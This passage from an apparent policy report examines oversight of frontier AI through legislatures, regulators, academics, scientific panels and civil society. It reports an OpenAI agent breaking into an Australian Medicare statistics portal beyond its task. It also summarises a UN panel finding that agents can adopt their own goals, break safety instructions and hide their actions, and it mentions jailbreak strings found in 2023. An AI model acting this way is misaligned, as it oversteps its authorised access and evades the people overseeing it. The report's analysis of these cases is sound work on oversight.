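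When legislators learn facts in closed sessions, voters can't act on them. Three months before the leaks, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew the answer was wrong because he sat on the intelligence committee, whose members receive secret briefings, but secrecy rules kept him from telling the public.

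| Means of control | What secrecy does to it | Partial repair |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Officials can rely on an interpretation that outsiders have never read | Publish important interpretations with the sensitive facts removed |
| Budget | Nobody outside can tell what the money buys | Publish totals and staff numbers, and show a cleared committee the rest |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Officials refuse to answer, or answer only in private | A cleared committee with its own technical staff and the right to publish a summary |
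| Published reasons | People learn the decision but not the grounds | A public version that describes the danger and leaves out the method |
| Judicial review | The company cannot answer evidence it has not seen | A judge reads the file, and a cleared advocate argues against the government |

These repairs depend on who controls publication. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, in October 2019. The report was not published until July 2020, seven months after a general election. A committee overseeing AI would need a publication deadline that ministers could not extend. It could safely publish how many models the regulator had examined and how often a minister had overruled the regulator's staff, since neither number would help anyone build a weapon.

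### The Medicare breach

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and Australia's Parliament had to find out what had happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from official emails and text messages. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra), the agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. It failed to get private data from a federal health institute, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands on the server without a password and read some internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

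OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed a public address for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. OpenAI took about 55 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to pass the message on. A rule requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 days.

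Parliament had created a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August, before the government knew about the breach. Hastie, Duniam and Violi (2026), in *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, claimed that the idea came from the opposition. A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that the two main parties dominated the committee and that the public had only 16 working days to make submissions.

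A separate Senate inquiry, led by the Greens, invited Altman and Dario Amodei to a hearing on 1 October. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that neither agreed to attend and that both companies blamed the short notice. The inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, objected that "this can't all be done behind closed doors". Australian committees can summon witnesses but have no practical way to enforce a summons against someone who stays in California.

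OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to the joint committee on 6 October. Members asked why the company had waited so long. Kwon replied that it had wanted to understand the facts first, and admitted that it should have given partial information sooner. Members also asked why nobody had called a minister. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to technical contacts.

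Kwon agreed that without the email the breach "might not have been discovered", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government had thus depended on the developer to tell it about a breach of its own system. Kwon told members that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during training, which had let it warn New South Wales of another hack within 48 hours. Both OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome compulsory incident reporting.

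The committee could check little of this. New South Wales could confirm when its warning arrived, but the committee had only Anthropic's word that the company had searched its records and found no Australian cases. The hearing was more useful for getting a public explanation than for establishing facts.

On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a "rapid review" by its own agencies. It promised an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties, and independent model assessments by the AI Safety Institute. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes another proposal, which would make it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The hearing was not the only reason for these commitments, because the prime minister had ordered the review in September. Some of the recommendations are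 also weaker than the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the third is only for the government to "consider" compulsory reporting with deadlines.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported in September that a taskforce would examine whether the company had broken the law. But HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says federal police later told a parliamentary inquiry they had not begun investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

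The government has kept the full review secret, apparently for national security reasons. Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email, helped carry out the review. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the report showed Australia's cyber protections to be "really good", but nobody outside government can verify this. The details of the nine-day delay came from almost 100 pages of messages that a minister released on 23 November after Senator Fatima Payman asked for them. The public therefore learned more about the government's mistakes from one senator's request for documents than from the review.

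### The Congress elected in November 2026

Democrats in the US Congress will have stronger powers to investigate from January, when they will chair the committees and control subpoenas. They won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats' plans include investigating AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the administration's chip exports and Nvidia's leadership. Wiblin, who wants AI development to slow down, suggests asking companies under oath which models they are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing safety tests. Lying to Congress is a crime, so those answers would be more credible than a press release.

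Members of Congress also have many bills ready, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several. Mark Warner, who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, wants a federal standards institute to lead the testing of models. Maria Cantwell would require developers to promptly report any loss of control over their agents. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence.

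Congress has not decided who should lead its oversight of AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs then lobbied against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. A special panel could build expertise that scattered committees lack, but it would also give companies a single group of members to win over.

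President Trump's veto is a bigger obstacle than the filibuster, in which a minority of senators blocks a vote by prolonging debate. Democrats need only four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 31 in the House.

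Wiblin sees ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures with very broad support, perhaps including whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. It could attach AI rules to bills that a president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate could also reject nominees for posts that deal with AI, and both chambers could hold hearings. A president might still veto the defence bill, as Trump did in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a law that shields internet companies from lawsuits. Congress overrode that veto and might override another.

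### State laws and preemption

Preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and Trump later ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. AP reported in December 2026 that lawmakers still disagreed about whether new federal rules should preempt state laws.

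Supporters of preemption want to spare companies from following several sets of rules for one model. They also argue that because a frontier model is sold in every state, California's legislature can in effect write rules for Texans, who cannot vote its members out. Finally, national security is a federal responsibility, and state officials usually cannot see the classified evidence.

Opponents reply that states have passed laws while Congress has mostly held hearings. States also provide a second check if a federal regulator is captured or idle. In August, the Office of the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the July intrusion without needing federal approval. A developer with billions in revenue can also afford to comply with several sets of rules more easily than a small company that sells hiring software in 50 states. The case for overriding the states is therefore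 weaker for frontier models than for ordinary AI products.

Much depends on whether federal law sets a ceiling or a floor for state rules. A ceiling stops states from requiring more, even if the federal rule turns out to be too weak. A floor, as in the reworked FRONTIER Act, overrides only weaker state laws, but developers then face stricter rules in any state that adopts them.

The regulation of car emissions offers a compromise. Federal law generally forbids states to set their own standards for new cars, but California can obtain a waiver and other states can copy its rules, so manufacturers face at most two standards. The arrangement depends on the federal government's consent, and in 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several of California's waivers.

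Preemption is also the most valuable concession that supporters of regulation can offer the industry. Its value may be rising, because Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November and won attorney general's offices in five states, including Texas and Ohio.

### How capture happens

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They tend to beat the public because each company has more at stake than each citizen. Suppose a testing rule would cost five developers $200 million each and save 300 million people an average of $10 in expected harm. The total benefit would be three times the total cost, but a developer could sensibly spend millions fighting the rule, and few citizens would take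 the time to defend it for $10.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts about capture in American AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The study came before Trump's second term and the large election spending on AI. The experts mainly feared that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions politicians consider. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts don't measure how much each channel changed policy.

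Later events illustrate these channels. Anthropic set the agenda by drafting a bill, because legislators who start from a company's text end up arguing about its clauses. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's power came from information, because it chose when the government would learn of the breach. Australia's security agencies have urged the government to gain "access and influence" by letting frontier companies train models in the country. A government that wants such benefits may hesitate to fine the companies that can provide them.

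People also move between government and industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Jeffrey Bleich, who spoke for Anthropic at the Australian hearing, is a former US ambassador to Australia. These moves are not evidence of wrongdoing, but political contacts are worth money. In a 2012 study, the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost an average of 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office.

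The prospect of an industry job does not always make officials lenient. A 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms that defend the agency's targets had, on average, been tougher enforcers. They may have wanted to show future employers how good they were. An AI regulator might also attract ambitious specialists because working there leads to better-paid jobs.

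### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025. Meta spent over $26 million that year, though much of that went to lobbying on subjects other than AI.

Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. These sums date from before most of the campaign and are not final spending totals for either side.

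Despite the money spent on the election, voters chose a Congress that is keener on regulation. Its new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53. But spending can influence politicians without changing who wins, because a legislator who sees a colleague attacked for sponsoring an AI law may decide not to sponsor one.

### Expertise and rival lobbies

Regulators can have contact with industry without being captured by it. A regulator who refused to talk to developers would write worse rules, because the developers' engineers know things that nobody else does. Companies can also support a rule because it is sensible. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss therefore proposed a demanding test in 2013. To prove capture, a critic must show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the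 industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about. By this standard, Anthropic's draft bill is evidence that the company tried to influence Congress, but not that Congress was captured.

Campaign groups lobby too. AP reports that in December 2026 Irreplaceable, which wants to halt all frontier development, launched a campaign costing at least $1 million. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about AI catastrophe, helped pay for AI advisers in congressional offices through a fellowship programme. Critics worried that the advisers would draw attention away from more immediate harms such as discrimination. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic, so industry and campaigners were not entirely separate.

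Campaign groups do not profit from weak rules the way developers do, but they can still be wrong, and nobody elected them. Rules on influence should therefore apply to both. Officials could disclose their meetings with companies and campaigners, and name any outside group that supplied wording for a bill.

A waiting period before officials can join a developer would also help, though a long one would make recruitment harder. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people able to test models and investigate incidents. If a regulator cannot hire such people, it will have to borrow them from the companies it regulates.

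## Academic researchers and scientific panels

Universities employ many people who understand frontier AI and do not work for its developers. These researchers can test models, check other people's tests and train future regulators. Governments recruit academics to panels that summarise research for officials.

### Testing that nobody commissioned

Academics can study questions that no client would pay for. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph. The software was wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, and about lighter-skinned men less than 1 per cent of the time. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, still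 had error rates of about 31 and 23 per cent for the same group. The comparison suggests that publicity led the companies to improve their software, although the researchers had not chosen the companies at random.

Academics also publish their methods so that others can repeat the work. Suppose the 40 networks on which the evaluator tested Heron were a random sample of hospital networks. Heron broke into 12 of them, or 30 per cent, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be from 18 to 45 per cent. If a university team repeated the test on 400 networks and again got 30 per cent, the range would narrow to 26 to 35 per cent. The team might also notice a mistake in the first test.

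University researchers can usually publish without anyone's permission, whereas METR has to accept some redactions from Anthropic. The main weakness of academic research is that it is slow. Peer review can take a year, by which time a developer may have replaced the model being studied. AI researchers therefore tend to post papers online before reviewers have looked for errors. Universities also reward discoveries more than replications, so a young researcher who spends a year confirming someone else's result may harm her career.

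### Access, computing power and money

Outsiders can usually only send requests to a company's model and read its answers. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that this access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Researchers could use the model's weights to search for dangerous behaviour that ordinary questions do not trigger, and documents about its training to investigate where that behaviour came from.

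Open models already give researchers part of this access. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used them to develop strings of text that made a model answer requests it should refuse. The strings also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. Bengio's proposal to restrict the most advanced open models would therefore make some oversight harder, unless researchers got access some other way.

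Academics also have far less computing power than companies. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, up from 40 per cent in 2019. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened that year at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 AI chips, while Elon Musk's company xAI had about 200,000 in a single data centre. Researchers outside the United States and China are even worse off. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to a July report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's new advisory body.

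This gap hinders some kinds of research more than others. If each attempt by Heron to break into a network cost $50, a university could pay for 1,000 attempts with a $50,000 grant. But a team that wanted to know which part of Heron's training made it so good at hacking would have to train several versions of the model, which no university could afford. The team could train much smaller models instead, though the results might not apply to Heron.

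Governments have begun to give researchers access to computing power. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The federal pilot relies partly on contributions from Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so some researchers depend on companies they might want to criticise.

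Companies also pay for much academic research directly. In 2021 Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla studied AI professors at four leading North American universities. Of those who disclosed their funding, more than half had received money from large technology companies. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in 2023 that about 70 per cent of new American AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. They also found that US government agencies outside defence spent $1.5 billion on AI research in 2021, while industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI. The industry figure covers much more than research, but the gap has probably grown since.

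Evidence from medicine suggests that industry funding can affect results. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those with industry sponsors were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results. Sponsors may have backed more promising products, so this does not prove that researchers distorted their findings. A levy on AI developers, distributed by a public research council, could fund research without letting a company choose who gets the money.

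### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Researchers test a model's safeguards by trying to make the model misbehave, which companies' terms of service often forbid. The company can then close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on the site.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for people who test AI models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue testers who acted in good faith, protected users' privacy and followed its rules for reporting weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter in support.

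The obvious objection is that a criminal could claim to be a researcher. When someone asks a model how to make a toxin, the company cannot tell the two apart from the request alone. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or another independent body vet researchers in advance, or that companies give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Vetting seems better for dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, because an appeal comes after the model has answered.

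Companies have only partly adopted the idea. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that AI companies can adopt.

The EU code of practice is more demanding. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to publish the criteria for choosing them. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow certain rules. They can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. But the code is voluntary and each company picks its own evaluators, so researchers it turns down get no protection.

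American law does less for outside researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to bring charges under the main anti-hacking statute for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. In 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to exempt AI safety researchers from a ban on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought their problems came mainly from companies' control over accounts. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but not outside researchers.

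### From research to advice

A minister cannot read thousands of technical papers, so a scientific panel reads them for her. Governments or a parliament write a mandate, which sets what the panel may study. Someone then selects the members, who divide up the subject, read the research and draft a text. Other experts check the draft, and governments may comment on it or have to approve it. A government or company can try to weaken the advice at any of these stages.

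The EU's AI Act created a panel of up to 60 experts to help enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission chooses them for two-year terms and requires them to be independent of developers. The panel can send the AI Office formal alerts about models it suspects of posing a concrete risk at EU level, and it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. It may therefore see evidence that developers have kept private, whereas most panels can only summarise what others have published.

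Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in Britain. Bengio chairs it, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise him. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) had writers from universities, think tanks and the testing organisation Apollo Research, among others. Governments' nominees comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, so the project depends on one government for its daily work. Time magazine reported that the United States withheld its support from the 2026 edition after backing the first.

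The UN General Assembly set up a panel in August 2025 to assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Its members may describe policies but not prescribe them. The founding resolution excludes military AI, so the panel does not cover weapons or armed forces' use of frontier models, which are among the dangers citizens are least able to check for themselves.

| Panel | Who chooses the members | What it produces | Governments' control over the text |
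|---|---|---|---|
| EU panel of independent experts | European Commission | Advice and formal alerts | No approval of alerts |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair chooses writers; governments nominate advisers | A report about once a year, with shorter updates | Comments through their nominees |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | Annual reports and briefs on particular subjects | None |
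| UN climate panel | Governments nominate, and a group of scientists whom they elect selects | Assessments every six or seven years | Line-by-line approval of summaries |

The bodies working on AI are less separate than the table suggests. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, whose first report cites the International AI Safety Report. Many other people contribute to both, but if he misjudged a risk, the mistake could influence both. A government that wanted a second opinion would learn more from a panel with different leaders and evidence.

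### Forty members and a vote

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the others. Their three-year terms began on 12 February 2026. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

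The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She also objected to attempts to regulate or stifle AI, though the panel has no power to do either. The United States, which has most of the leading AI developers, has therefore rejected the panel's authority from the start, although two American scientists sit on it.

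Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member because of his links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. Britain urged the panel's members to publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the founding resolution left these rules open because governments could not agree on them.

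Governments agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, yet Oweke notes that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American ones. Those four are not independent by a strict definition, though they may know things about frontier models that professors do not. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested a limit of three experts with industry ties in each working group, and separate advisory councils for industry and civil society. The panel could question companies through the industry council without giving their employees a say over its conclusions.

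### The UN panel's first findings

The UN panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, days before governments gathered in Geneva to discuss AI policy. Its members found that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. They also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

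Ressa told reporters that the panel included a finding only if it had broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This caution makes the report harder to dismiss as the opinion of one faction. But it worsens the evidence dilemma, because the first scientists to notice a new danger are usually in a minority. The panel could publish minority opinions, as many courts do, so that governments hear early warnings without mistaking them for settled science.

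On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the attack on Hugging Face. The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: a goal that conflicts with people's intentions, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present that summer.

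The panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel on why better models may not solve this. An AI system that makes a mistake because it lacks knowledge can improve with training, but a more capable system with the wrong goal may pursue that goal more effectively.

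The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, including incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. It also covers legal liability, which could make developers pay for harm and give their insurers a reason to demand precautions. The brief makes no recommendations and does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen.

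The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It could judge this evidence independently, but it gathered none of its own from inside OpenAI, and METR studied only one week of the agents' activity. If OpenAI left something important out of its account of May and June, the panel probably missed it.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the agents in the attack did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the panel treated a company's failure of security and oversight as a technical mystery about the model. They would rather rely on corporate liability, which does not require settling a scientific dispute about catastrophe. They also criticise the panel for describing agents in human terms, for example as having "willingly" made a sacrifice for the group.

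Their point about liability is good, because a court can find a company careless without deciding whether its agents had goals. But the panel did acknowledge the security failures, and it warned that its words for goals and cheating were shorthand for behaviour. Blaming the company also leaves the technical question unanswered. If training tends to produce agents that look for ways around their restrictions, a careful company will face the same problem, and its engineers will need to know why it happens.

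### The price of government approval

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments much more control. Governments help set the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line, while scientists remain responsible for the evidence. Ministers will then find it awkward to dismiss the summary as propaganda, because their own officials approved it.

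Governments may still decline to endorse a report after approving its summary. In October 2018 they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait stopped a UN climate conference from "welcoming" the report. Governments can also remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they cut charts showing emissions by country income group from another IPCC summary. The charts stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

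Such a long delay would be even more serious for AI. Oweke says the IPCC's cycle takes six to seven years, partly because experts review the drafts so thoroughly, and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. An AI report published in 2026 after six years of work would have been started in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. The UN panel took four months, and cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would double at least ten times in six years.

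Oweke notes that the UN panel's briefs, which are produced faster than its annual reports, get less scientific scrutiny. The panel issued the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and plans to post updates. This is reasonable when governments need advice within weeks, as long as later versions make the corrections easy to find.

Governments could have some influence without a veto. They could choose the questions and send comments by a fixed date, and the panel could publish those comments with its replies. The United States might still reject the result, but the power to approve the text would have let it block the report.

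### Advice and decisions

Critics can object that people are free to ignore what panels tell them. UN India's *AI explained* describes the UN panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, and its reports do not require developers to change anything.

Good science does not by itself justify giving scientists the power to stop a model, because forty experts with that power whom voters could not dismiss would be what Dahl called guardians.

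A law can instead require elected politicians to respond to the advice. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created an independent committee that recommends limits on the country's emissions. Ministers can set a different limit but must publish their reasons, and they must respond in Parliament to the committee's regular progress reports. Ministers followed its advice on the level of the first six limits, but the committee has often complained that their policies were too weak to meet them. This suggests that a duty to respond changes targets more easily than policies.

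The EU panel's alerts come closest to this arrangement for frontier AI, because the AI Office has to decide within two weeks whether to act on them. The Commission would find it harder to ignore an alert for political reasons if it had to explain publicly why it was not acting, leaving out any details that could help an attacker.

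## Civil society organisations

Scientific panels can only advise, and officials can usually ignore their advice with few consequences. Civil society organisations try to increase those consequences. They publicise what companies do, take them to court, help legislators write laws, represent particular groups and mobilise voters.

### Five kinds of work

Some organisations monitor governments and companies and publish what they find. India's Internet Freedom Foundation maps the country's facial-recognition projects. Such work is difficult when officials stay silent. In 2024 Argentina's government created a unit to use AI for security, including surveillance of social media, and several organisations filed freedom-of-information requests about it. The government never answered, according to an Argentinian consultant quoted in *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* by CIVICUS, a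 worldwide alliance of civil society groups.

Other organisations go to court. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview AI, which had built a facial-recognition database from billions of online photographs. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed to stop offering the database to most private businesses in the United States. The ACLU could bring the case because an Illinois law lets private parties sue over the misuse of people's faces. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a charity that caught a developer breaking its own safety framework could only ask the state to act.

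Legislators also rely on outside groups for expertise. Encode, a student-founded advocacy group, co-sponsored SB 53, which in California means it helped shape the bill and argue for it. The governor signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, a stricter bill that Encode had also co-sponsored.

Unions represent particular groups of workers. The Writers Guild of America, whose members write films and television programmes, went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. The guild had leverage because the studios needed its members' work, whereas hospital patients who might be harmed by a cyberattack have nothing similar to withhold.

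Finally, organisations can mobilise voters. In 2018 a Californian campaign collected more than 600,000 signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot. Legislators quickly passed a privacy law in exchange for the measure's withdrawal. Alastair Mactaggart, a wealthy property developer, had paid for most of the campaign.

### Drafting the EU code of practice

Civil society had an unusually large formal role in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes the reporting duties described earlier. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 people from developers, other businesses, universities and civil society attended the online meeting that opened the drafting on 30 September 2024. Independent experts chaired four working groups and wrote three drafts before the final version. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing.

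Developers also got separate workshops with the chairs in each round of drafting. The Commission said this was because developers were the code's "main addressees". In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access. They said other participants were limited to large online meetings, where they typed in questions and voted for the ones they wanted answered.

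The difference in speaking time alone would have been large. If 1,000 participants had divided evenly among the four working groups, a two-hour meeting of one group would have given each participant less than 30 seconds. A two-hour workshop with 12 developers would have given each company ten minutes. The chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to further discussions, but the Commission announced this only with the third draft.

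The workshops could be justified because developers know which tests are feasible and because a voluntary code achieves little if nobody signs it. But the need for signatures also gave companies a bargaining advantage over charities, since only developers could threaten not to sign, and Meta refused to sign despite the workshops.

Civil society groups and members of the European Parliament objected when the third draft made it optional for developers to assess several risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination. Under the final code, developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but the only dangers they must always assess are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The critics therefore recovered part of what they had lost. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, told IAPP,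 an association of privacy professionals, that the text had important provisions on fundamental rights but that "model providers obtained important concessions". The drafts do not show whose arguments led to the changes.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later created a company under the nonprofit's control to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed that the company should run the business without the nonprofit's control, while the nonprofit would fund charitable work such as health and education. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge this because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, and *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's as "all of humanity".

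Two campaigns urged the attorneys general to intervene. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 Californian nonprofits, wanted them to make OpenAI transfer its assets to an independent charity. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) describes a precedent. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had started as a nonprofit, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. The other campaign, Not For Private Gain, brought together former OpenAI staff, lawyers and campaigners who wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

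In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned its plan to end the nonprofit's control. In October both attorneys general agreed not to oppose a revised plan, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must publish a progress report every year, make senior staff available to the attorney general every quarter, and give 21 days' notice before steps such as a change of control. The state can hire experts to review those steps at the nonprofit's expense.

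Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions and compares the result with the original plan.

| Issue | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission or profit | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission alone on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's control | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors and can stop a release |
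| Attorneys general | Almost no oversight of the company | Regular meetings and enforceable conditions |
| Control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) | No special role for the nonprofit | No special role for the nonprofit |
| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about $30 billion | About $130 billion, or 26 per cent |

The campaigners called this a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. OpenAI has dropped its promise that its nonprofit would govern AGI, roughly meaning AI that can do most human work. It has also dropped a cap on investors' profits, which would have sent any excess to the nonprofit. The nonprofit will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaigners fear that this gives the nonprofit's safety committee a reason to prefer speed.

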